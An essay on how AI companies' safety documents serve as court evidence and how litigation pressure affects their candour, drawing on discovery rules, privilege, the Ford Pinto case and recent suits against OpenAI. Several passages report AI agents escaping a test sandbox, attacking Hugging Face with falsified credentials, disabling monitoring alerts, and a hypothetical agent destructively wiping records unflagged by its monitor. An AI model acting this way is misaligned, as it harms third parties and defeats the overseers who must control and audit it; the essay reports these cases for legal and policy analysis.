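# AI Safety Documents as Court Evidence and What That Does to Their Honesty

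## Safety documents and how they reach a court

AI companies write a lot about the dangers of their systems. Before releasing a model, they test whether it can, for example, break into computer networks, and whether it tries to get round human oversight. Staff record the results, argue over them and summarise them for outsiders. Engineers and regulators read these documents to judge whether a model is safe enough for a particular use.

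In the United States, people who sue an AI company can look in its safety documents for evidence of what the company knew and promised. State attorneys general, who can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf, look there too. Some laws also offer companies protection from lawsuits if they publish safety documents. A document meant to inform people about a risk may therefore help decide who pays for the harm, and its authors know this as they write.

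### Three groups of documents

Companies write for three audiences: the public, regulators and their own staff.

Companies publish a model card, or system card, with a new model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. A company can often choose how much to publish. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that Microsoft never published a report on its Bing Chat assistant, which threatened some users in 2023.

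Regulators receive incident reports, which cover things that have gone wrong, and risk reports, which cover things that might. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU's rules. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must document how they evaluate a model and how they tried to make it misbehave, and must open their records to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act gives no such access to people suing a developer. A separate proposal would have let them see records of high-risk systems, but the EU dropped it in 2025. Regulators can learn a good deal more than the public does. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control over AI agents to investigators and disclosed 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

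Companies also keep internal records, including test results, logs, chat messages, and the decision memos in which managers record why they approved a launch. Staff write much of this quickly for colleagues who already know the context, and nobody edits it for outsiders. These records can still become public. For example, evidence that a court unsealed in the *New York Times* case revealed private warnings by OpenAI and Microsoft employees that their products could replace journalism (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*).

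A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can belong to any of the three groups, depending on who receives it.

### From file to jury

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a customer's computers with little supervision. The company also builds a monitor, a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and flags dangerous ones. Before launch, an engineer tests the monitor on 60 staged dangerous actions, and it misses 12. The engineer posts the result in the team chat, and the company launches anyway. Eight months later, the agent wipes a customer's records in a series of small steps, the monitor flags none of them, and the customer sues in federal court.

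**Preservation.** The company must stop deleting relevant messages and logs once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be weeks before anyone files one. Under *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if the company loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can restore or replace them, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure the harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company, or end the case in the customer's favour, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the Duke journal *Judicature*, quotes the chair of the subcommittee that drafted the rule, who described its aims as promoting reasonable preservation, curing prejudice and deterring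 deliberate loss.

All of this concerns records that once existed. Rule 37(e) attaches no penalty to a company whose engineer never typed the message.

**Discovery** is the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. At first the company has to volunteer only material it may use to support its own case, so the customer's lawyers must request the rest, such as every document about tests of the monitor. The company has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. A request can cover anything relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the stakes, whether or not a jury could see it. This includes raw data, so the lawyers can ask for the log of the 60 trials. A court can also compel an outside firm that ran tests for the company to produce its copies.

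An attorney general can use a subpoena to formally demand records before filing a lawsuit. California served one on OpenAI on 30 September 2026, almost seven weeks before the state sued.

In discovery, lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's suit over the company's change into a for-profit. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. An internal safety decision can therefore come out in court through testimony alone. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that Musk lost the case that same month.

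**Privilege review.** Before a company hands over documents, its lawyers remove what the law lets them withhold. Privilege covers certain confidential communications, chiefly those seeking or giving legal advice. The work-product rule largely protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. The company must claim either protection openly and describe each withheld item well enough for the other side to challenge the claim. Neither protection would ordinarily cover an engineer's message to teammates about a test, written to help them decide whether to launch.

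The customer's lawyers now have the message, but the public may not see it, because a judge can restrict how the parties use trade secrets or order them to file documents under seal. Most civil suits end before trial, so the message may have its main effect in settlement negotiations, when lawyers on both sides read it and imagine how a jury would react.

**Use at trial.** Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Under U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it, and an employee's statement counts as the employer's if it concerns the employee's job and was made during the employment. The textbook section *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and admits to having been drinking. Many older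 decisions kept such an admission out of a case against the trucking company because the driver had no authority to speak for it, but the federal rule lets it in. Likewise, our engineer's chat message does not become hearsay under the federal rule because the engineer had no authority to speak for the company. California's state courts are stricter and ask whether the employee could speak for the company on the subject, but even there a lawyer may offer the message for a different purpose, to show that managers had been warned.

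Other rules also affect how much the message hurts the company, and some of them help it. A judge may exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. If the customer's lawyer reads out only the words "missed 12 of 60", the company can insist that jurors hear the rest of the message at the same time, along with any other statement that fairness requires. The company therefore has a practical reason to write the context next to the bad number. If the company repairs the monitor after the accident, the customer cannot use the repair to prove negligence, but this rule doesn't protect the test, which took place before the accident.

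A company has a harder time using its own records in its defence, because they are hearsay when the company offers them. The usual route to admission is the business records exception, which requires that someone with knowledge made the record at or near the time of the event, and that making such records was a regular practice. A reassuring memo written after the customer complained would be unlikely to qualify. If the company regularly logs a safety check before each launch and the log has no entry for this one, the customer may offer the missing entry as evidence that nobody did the check.

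### Why it matters what the company knew

The customer's case may turn on three legal terms.

- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same circumstances.
- Recklessness is going ahead despite awareness of a serious and unjustified risk.
- Punitive damages are money that a defendant must pay on top of compensation, as punishment for especially bad conduct and a deterrent to others.

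Knowledge matters to each of them, though not equally. For negligence, the question is what a reasonable company would have done, and Kierans and colleagues stress that common practice does not settle it. Their example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo put at risk without one. By the same reasoning, once the company has seen the monitor miss 12 times in 60, it can hardly call the danger speculative, and the argument moves to what a second check on the agent would have cost. A company can also be negligent over a danger that it should have discovered but did not, so never running the test would have been a poor defence.

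Recklessness is different because it usually depends on a person's actual state of mind. The chat message is close to direct evidence of that, if the customer can show that it reached someone with power over the launch. The same goes for punitive damages, which in many states require something like conscious disregard for the safety of others. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1981 decision that Casper and colleagues cite, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and the evidence included Ford's own crash tests. A company that thinks only about its legal exposure therefore gains more from not knowing about a danger where the penalties are heaviest.

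### Three parts of honesty

A safety document can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate, so it helps to split honesty into three parts: omitting nothing important, stating doubts plainly, and matching confidence to the evidence. Three versions of the monitor test result show how a document can fail at any of these.

| Version | Wording | Omits nothing important | States doubts plainly | Confidence matches evidence |
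|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, in the team chat | "The monitor is useless: it missed 12 of 60 dangerous actions, mostly multi-step ones, and we wrote all 60 ourselves, so the real rate could be worse." | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Cautious lawyer's edit | "Preliminary testing identified opportunities to improve the monitor's coverage of certain actions." | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Public report | "In internal testing our monitor caught 80% of dangerous actions, giving customers strong protection." | Lost | Lost | Lost |

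The engineer overstates the problem by calling a monitor that catches 48 of 60 dangerous actions "useless". The lawyer has a point in wanting the word removed, because a plaintiff's lawyer would welcome it. But the edit also removes the count and the weakness against multi-step actions. Although the edited version claims too little to be called overconfident, readers can't learn from the word "preliminary" what is in doubt or whether the monitor is likely to be better or worse than reported.

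Only the public version gives a percentage. The figure is correct, but that version omits that the test had just 60 trials. If those trials were a random sample of the dangerous actions the agent might take, a standard 95% interval for the true miss rate would run from about 12% to 32%. The real uncertainty is wider because the company's own staff invented the trials instead of sampling them at random, so the result is weak support for the claim of "strong protection."

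A fourth version would keep all the information: "The monitor missed 12 of 60 staged dangerous actions, mostly multi-step ones; we wrote the tests ourselves, so the real rate could be higher." This is almost the engineer's version with one insult removed, which suggests that legal review and candour can coexist, at least in principle. The lawyer's edit may not help the company much anyway, because the log of the 60 trials still exists and the customer can compare the two.

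### Two pressures on the writers

Two pressures could push a company away from that fourth version.

Staff who fear that an opposing lawyer will read their words may write less, write vaguely, or decline to run a test whose result they would have to record. Casper and colleagues argue that, without a legal duty to document dangers, companies have a perverse incentive to suppress records of them. As evidence they quote the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company. This shows that lawyers give such advice, but not how many engineers follow it or whether any product became more dangerous as a result. Casper and colleagues expect fear to have the opposite effect if the law requires documentation and outsiders examine it, because a company that must record its dangers, and knows a court may compare its records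 with those of its rivals, has a reason to deal with them. This argument also rests on incentives and needs testing.

The hope of legal protection also pushes companies to write more, because a good file may persuade a judge that a company took reasonable care, or may meet the conditions of a liability shield, a law that limits legal responsibility in return for certain steps. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure. They rely partly on research into nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that good governance records would count in an operator's favour. Such statements are weaker evidence than decided cases. The voluntary standards that a careful company could cite in its defence can also be cited against it. Kierans and colleagues think many AI developers already fall short of one such standard, because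 they have published no plan for halting development of an unacceptably risky system.

The same authors note that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry followed its formal compliance procedures while officials and operators overlooked uncomfortable safety problems. A company may likewise choose a procedure because it will look reasonable to a court, whether or not it lowers risk.

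The two pressures would leave different traces in the monitor case. Fear should lead to a missing message in the team chat, or a phone call in its place. Hope should add tests, sign-offs and pages to the formal file, making the 12 misses hard to find. Both could act on the same company at once. Its published reports would then grow while its internal record shrank, so an outsider could learn very little from a report's length about how candid the company had been.

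## How safety documents are used against AI companies

Lawyers use a company's safety documents to prove what it knew, that it broke a public promise, and what reasonable care required. In the monitor example, the engineer's chat message would show that staff knew about the 12 misses, and the public report's claim of "strong protection" would be the promise. If the company also had an internal rule that a second monitor must check any agent whose first monitor misses more than one dangerous action in ten, the customer could argue that the company had worked out what reasonable care required and hadn't done it.

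Most lawsuits of this kind against AI companies are recent, and the public knows them mainly through complaints, in which plaintiffs set out what they hope to prove. These claims remain allegations until the defendant admits them or a judge or jury accepts them.

### What the company knew

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco four months later. Their claims in the *First Amended Complaint* include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

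To show what OpenAI knew, the parents cite counts that they attribute to the company's own monitoring software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm. They allege that the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the number flagged rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

If those counts are right, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have seen the danger. But a score in a database doesn't prove that a person read it. To prove recklessness, the parents would probably have to link the scores to someone who could have acted, or persuade the court that a company consciously ignores a risk when it builds a detection system that triggers no response. Negligence would be easier to prove. A chatbot company that never scored messages would have no such counts to explain,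 but it would also have no way to spot a user in trouble.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It argued that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides were relying on records of the same conversations, and no court had yet tested either account.

Florida makes a broader allegation about what OpenAI knew. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. To prove that, Florida will need the warnings themselves or testimony from the people who gave them. Plaintiffs had already used internal research in the cases that ended in verdicts against Meta.

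### A broken promise: California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when hundreds of its agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the independent evaluator METR later investigated how the agents had worked together. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. When the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, the open questions were therefore whether OpenAI had misled people about how carefully it ran such tests and whether running them that way was unlawful.

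The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins with OpenAI's public assurances. According to the state, the company said that it had robust monitoring of its models, that it tested them in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) secure enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage, and that its experimental sessions took place under strict control and constant oversight.

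California alleges that these assurances were misleading. It says that during experiments, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards that it builds into its released models. It also says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, and the state cites this as evidence of poor monitoring.

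The state also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. An internal policy can be more useful to a plaintiff than a public assurance because it may specify who has to check what, and when, whereas people can argue at length about whether monitoring was "robust".

Some of the state's material comes from documents in which OpenAI was candid. Boone (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cited two of them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If OpenAI had kept both findings to itself, the state would have had less to quote, but other developers would have missed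 two useful warnings.

#### The incidents and the subpoenas

The state says OpenAI admitted "over 80" losses of control to investigators, while the company made 27 public. The gap may well reflect concealment, but the two totals could also be based on different definitions. "Loss of control" might cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden file to the attack on Hugging Face, and a public report might group several episodes together. A list with the date and a short description of each incident would do much to settle the question.

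California alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the state, the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Vinyas (2026) argued in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a forum summary of the whole complaint, that if this is true, it is hard to believe that OpenAI's public statements about transparency are in good faith. Companies often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena. Descriptions of how an agent broke into a network could help an attacker, but a company can give investigators sensitive material in confidence, so security alone would not explain withholding a basic list of incidents from them.

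#### The legal claims

California relies on two general laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Vinyas, the state argues that OpenAI acted fraudulently by making misleading statements about safety, and because its agents used impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to get into other people's systems. The state also argues that developing highly capable models without matching safeguards is unfair. California courts judge misleading statements by whether they were likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive.

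The other law concerns public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that the break-ins obstructed people's use of their property, and that OpenAI's testing puts anyone in California with an internet-connected device at risk. In this argument, the victims are the owners of the attacked systems and the public. Vinyas notes that in most of the other states' suits against OpenAI, the rogue agents matter mainly because OpenAI allegedly hid them from ChatGPT users.

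The state wants court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger, repayment of money gained unlawfully, and surrender of profits. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Penalties for misleading statements could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after counting misleading communications individually.

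OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, a claim that conflicts with the state's account of the subpoenas.

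Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case was then six days old, and the court had made no findings.

### SB 53 and the Midas Project's complaints

California also has a law specifically for AI safety documents, though Bonta's suit doesn't rest on it. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

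SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

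The exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework. If a company honestly misreads its own rules, skips a required test and announces that it has complied, it may have a defence to the charge of misleading the public, but SB 53 provides no such defence for skipping the test.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking this law. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

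OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

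Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, which seems right. OpenAI did publish its interpretation, which is better than applying it silently, but it did so in the report on the model that a stricter reading would have delayed.

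The second accusation came in September. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the watchdog says has no assessment for loss of control.

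OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet regulatory requirements. OpenAI's response doesn't explain the missing tiers. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and both accusations remain the Midas Project's reading of public documents.

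Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, stressed in September that companies choose the rules and the law only requires them to follow through. He meant this as a criticism of OpenAI, but it also shows a weakness in SB 53. A watchdog can check a company's promise to assign a numbered tier in four categories, but it is almost impossible to catch a company breaking a promise to "consider relevant risks". Lawyers who advise on the next framework have presumably noticed that vague promises carry less legal risk.

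### What reasonable care required

Jurors can also judge a company's conduct against its own rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to use an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care required. Jurors do not have to accept the rules as the right standard, but they can ask why the employer didn't follow them.

The Raines base this kind of argument on OpenAI's instructions to its models. They allege that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 the company replaced the refusal with an instruction not to end the conversation. They argue that OpenAI gave up a safer rule. A jury might disagree, since a flat refusal can leave a person in distress without help. OpenAI's written reasons for the change could matter a great deal.

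Another plaintiff, Michael Lines, has added a claim called negligent undertaking to the usual claims about product defects and failure to warn (*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026). In general, American law doesn't oblige a bystander to rescue a stranger, but a person who starts a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care. The same reasoning might apply to an AI company that announces it will watch for users in danger. A company that announced nothing would be harder to sue on this theory. Some courts give internal rules little weight because they do not want to punish employers for setting high standards.

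### The Pinto case

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* shows how the same documents can prove both knowledge and lack of care. In 1972 a car hit a stalled Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that sum in 1981.

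The jury saw Ford's own crash tests, in which fuel tanks leaked after impacts at around 20 miles per hour. It also heard what a safer design would have cost. According to the appeals court, changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Another document, from 1971, recommended delaying protective parts for the tank until 1976, which would save $20.9 million.

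Most people remember a different document, a 1973 memo in which Ford staff weighed the cost of preventing fuel leaks against the value of the lives saved. They assumed the change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, and valued these at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each. The benefit came to about $49.5 million, and the cost, at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, to about $137 million.

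Gary Schwartz, a law professor, found in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the jury in *Grimshaw* never saw the memo, because the judge had kept it out of evidence. Ford had prepared the memo for the federal auto safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over, and it did not address the Pinto's rear-end collisions. The figure of $200,000 per life came from the regulator's own work. Schwartz also concluded that the Pinto's overall safety record was ordinary for a small car of its time, though the Pinto did worse than others on fires after rear-end collisions.

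The crash tests are an easy case for disclosure. Ford ran them for good engineering reasons, and without them Grimshaw would have had much weaker proof that Ford knew the tank was dangerous. The memo is a harder case because regulators need analyses of this kind, yet this one damaged Ford's reputation for decades without ever reaching the jury. If a regulator asks an AI company how many deaths a safeguard would prevent and what it would cost, the company's lawyers will probably remember the Pinto and advise against giving figures.

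### What a company tells investors

Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can also sue over safety statements. In 2020 the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in software from SolarWinds, whose customers included federal agencies. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

The regulator compared a security statement on the company's website, which described strong controls on passwords and system access, with what employees had written internally. An engineer had warned that the remote access setup was "not very secure", and Brown had written in a presentation that the state of security left critical assets very vulnerable.

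In July 2024 a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, threw out most of the case. He considered the company's blog posts, podcasts and press releases too vague to support a fraud claim, and he found the risk warnings in its securities filings adequate. But he let the claim about the website statement go ahead, because the statement described specific practices that the internal messages contradicted. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, without a trial or any finding that SolarWinds had committed fraud. It said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

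The judge's ruling gives companies a reason to be vague when they describe their security in public, because the case against SolarWinds could proceed over its specific statements but not its general boasts. It also gives them a reason to be specific about what might go wrong, because SolarWinds's risk warnings helped its defense.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. It told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It said it based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

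Fraud claims like the SEC's usually require proof that the defendant meant to deceive or was reckless. People who buy shares under a registration statement don't have to prove either. They can sue the company if the registration statement contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Saying nothing about the threshold would therefore also have been risky for Anthropic. Here the fear of a lawsuit encourages disclosure, at least of facts that would matter to the share price.

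### Calling for a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

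Antitrust law allows competitors to hold the same opinion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs alleging an agreement between competitors must set out facts that plausibly suggest one, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Public statements that everyone should slow down are weak evidence of an agreement, since people who believe in a danger might each say so independently. The statements would be much stronger evidence if discovery turned up private messages fixing who would delay what. The subscribers can present Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he thought the talks were legally risky, and Anthropic can answer that people who are secretly colluding don't usually ask the government for permission.

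Companies also face the opposite accusation. Eight weeks after the subscribers sued, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to freeze development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and other reported incidents, such as an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The nonprofits also quote the executives' own warnings that such systems could cause catastrophic harm, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the suit when the post was published.

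An executive who warns of catastrophe and calls for a slowdown therefore gives both groups of plaintiffs material. The nonprofits can use the warning to ask why the company carried on, and the subscribers can use the call for a slowdown to ask whom the company had agreed to slow down with. Even unsuccessful suits can make a company's lawyers want to review such speeches in advance.

### A good record as a defence

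Ford also won a Pinto case in 1980, when an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide in the deaths of three young women in a 1973 Pinto. The judge had excluded many of Ford's internal documents, most of them about earlier versions of the car. Ford's lawyers argued that other small cars would not have survived so violent an impact either. They also presented evidence of how hard the company had worked to recall Pintos in the weeks before the crash, which counted in its favour.

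OpenAI has used its records in a similar way outside court. When the Midas Project accused it in February, the company replied that GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through its full testing and governance process, and it cited the published system card and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. SB 53's good-faith exception would make such records more useful, because a company defending a statement as reasonable needs to prove what it knew when it made the statement. A test log and a dated memo recording staff doubts would prove this far better than an executive's recollection two years later, but they would also reveal any doubt that the statement left out.

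Compliance vendors are already basing advice on Bonta's lawsuit. The Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* tells companies to treat their public descriptions of safety controls as claims that a regulator could test against internal records. It also recommends keeping a searchable incident register and records showing that safeguards were working over time. A company that followed this advice would be easier to investigate and would probably understand its own systems better.

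The vendor also advises companies to write down every exception to a safeguard, give it a time limit and have a named person approve it, arguing that a "documented, justified exception is defensible". In the monitor case, a manager would accept the 12 misses for three months and explain why in writing. This record would help the company only if the reasons were good. If the manager had written that a competitor was about to launch, the customer's lawyer would read that sentence to the jury.

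## Legal privilege and its limits

If the manager had mentioned the competitor in a confidential email asking the company's lawyer whether the launch was legally risky, the customer's lawyer would probably never have seen that sentence. Privilege lets a company discuss a danger frankly with its lawyers without creating evidence for its opponents. Many companies have tried to stretch it by having lawyers commission security investigations, join chat channels or oversee tests of AI models, but judges have often rejected these attempts.

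### What the two protections cover

The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued against Meta in October 2025, lists the traditional elements of attorney-client privilege. The communication must relate to seeking legal advice from a lawyer who is acting as a lawyer. The client must make it in confidence and must not have given up the protection, for example by telling outsiders. Whoever claims the privilege must prove that it applies.

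A company can speak to a lawyer only through its employees, so courts had to decide which employees' communications are privileged. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company had learned that a foreign subsidiary might have made improper payments to officials. Its general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who could act on the legal advice. The US Supreme Court rejected that limit, because more junior staff often have the information a lawyer needs, and let Upjohn withhold the answers.

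The facts themselves are not privileged. The tax authorities couldn't read what the managers had told the lawyers, but they could ask the same people about the payments, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. In the monitor case, even if the engineer reported the 12 misses in a privileged memo to the company's lawyer, the customer's lawyer could still ask the engineer under oath how many dangerous actions the monitor had missed. The engineer's original chat message also doesn't become privileged if somebody later forwards it to a lawyer.

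Lawyers often need technical help to understand a client's problem. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court in New York extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who worked for a law firm. The court compared him to an interpreter for a client who speaks a foreign language. It added that the privilege does not apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. The privilege could cover an outside team of AI testers on the same terms.

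Companies often create a document for both legal and business reasons, and most federal courts decide whether it is privileged by asking which purpose was the main one. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., is more generous. In a 2014 case about a defence contractor's internal fraud investigation, it asked only whether legal advice was one of the significant purposes. The Supreme Court later took a case on the question but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding. Federal courts in California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, look for the main purpose, so a developer there will struggle to withhold a test report that managers used to decide on a launch.

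Work-product protection comes from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), in which the Supreme Court refused to make a lawyer hand over his notes of interviews with survivors of a sunken tugboat. It can also cover material that a company's staff and consultants prepare for an expected lawsuit. An opponent may still obtain the factual parts if it badly needs them and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship, but courts protect the lawyer's own opinions much more closely. Many judges deny protection if the company would have produced much the same document with no lawsuit in prospect, which usually rules out the results of a test it runs before every launch.

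### Hiring a lawyer to commission a routine report

Judges have often applied these rules in lawsuits over data breaches. After a breach, a company needs a technical investigation to get the intruder out, and it also expects its customers to sue. According to Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's summary of the cases, courts used to give great weight to an outside lawyer's role in directing the work. In 2017, a court let the credit bureau Experian withhold its investigators' report partly for this reason. Later that year, a federal court in Oregon examined a similar claim by the health insurer Premera Blue Cross more closely.

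Premera hired the security firm Mandiant in 2014 to review its systems, and Mandiant found malicious software in January 2015. Premera then brought in outside lawyers and had Mandiant report to them and label its communications as privileged. The judge concluded that Mandiant was still doing the ordinary job Premera had hired it for, and that reporting to lawyers did not make its work protected.

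Capital One lost a similar argument in 2020, after a hacker took data on about 100 million people in the United States. The bank already had Mandiant on retainer when its outside lawyers, from Debevoise, signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same services. Capital One first paid from a fund it classed as "business critical", and it gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without a lawsuit.

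Both companies sensibly hired investigators before they needed them. A firm that already knows the network can respond faster, but its earlier work makes the later report look routine, a problem Debevoise calls a Catch-22.

The retailer Target avoided the problem after its 2013 breach by running two investigations. One team worked for the business, while another gathered what the lawyers needed to advise the company, and in 2015 a court accepted that the lawyers' investigation was privileged. This method fails if the business investigation isn't actually carried out. After hackers broke into the law firm Clark Hill, the firm said it had used two vendors, one for business and one for legal advice. The judge found no evidence that the business vendor had done any work on the incident and ordered Clark Hill to hand over the other vendor's report.

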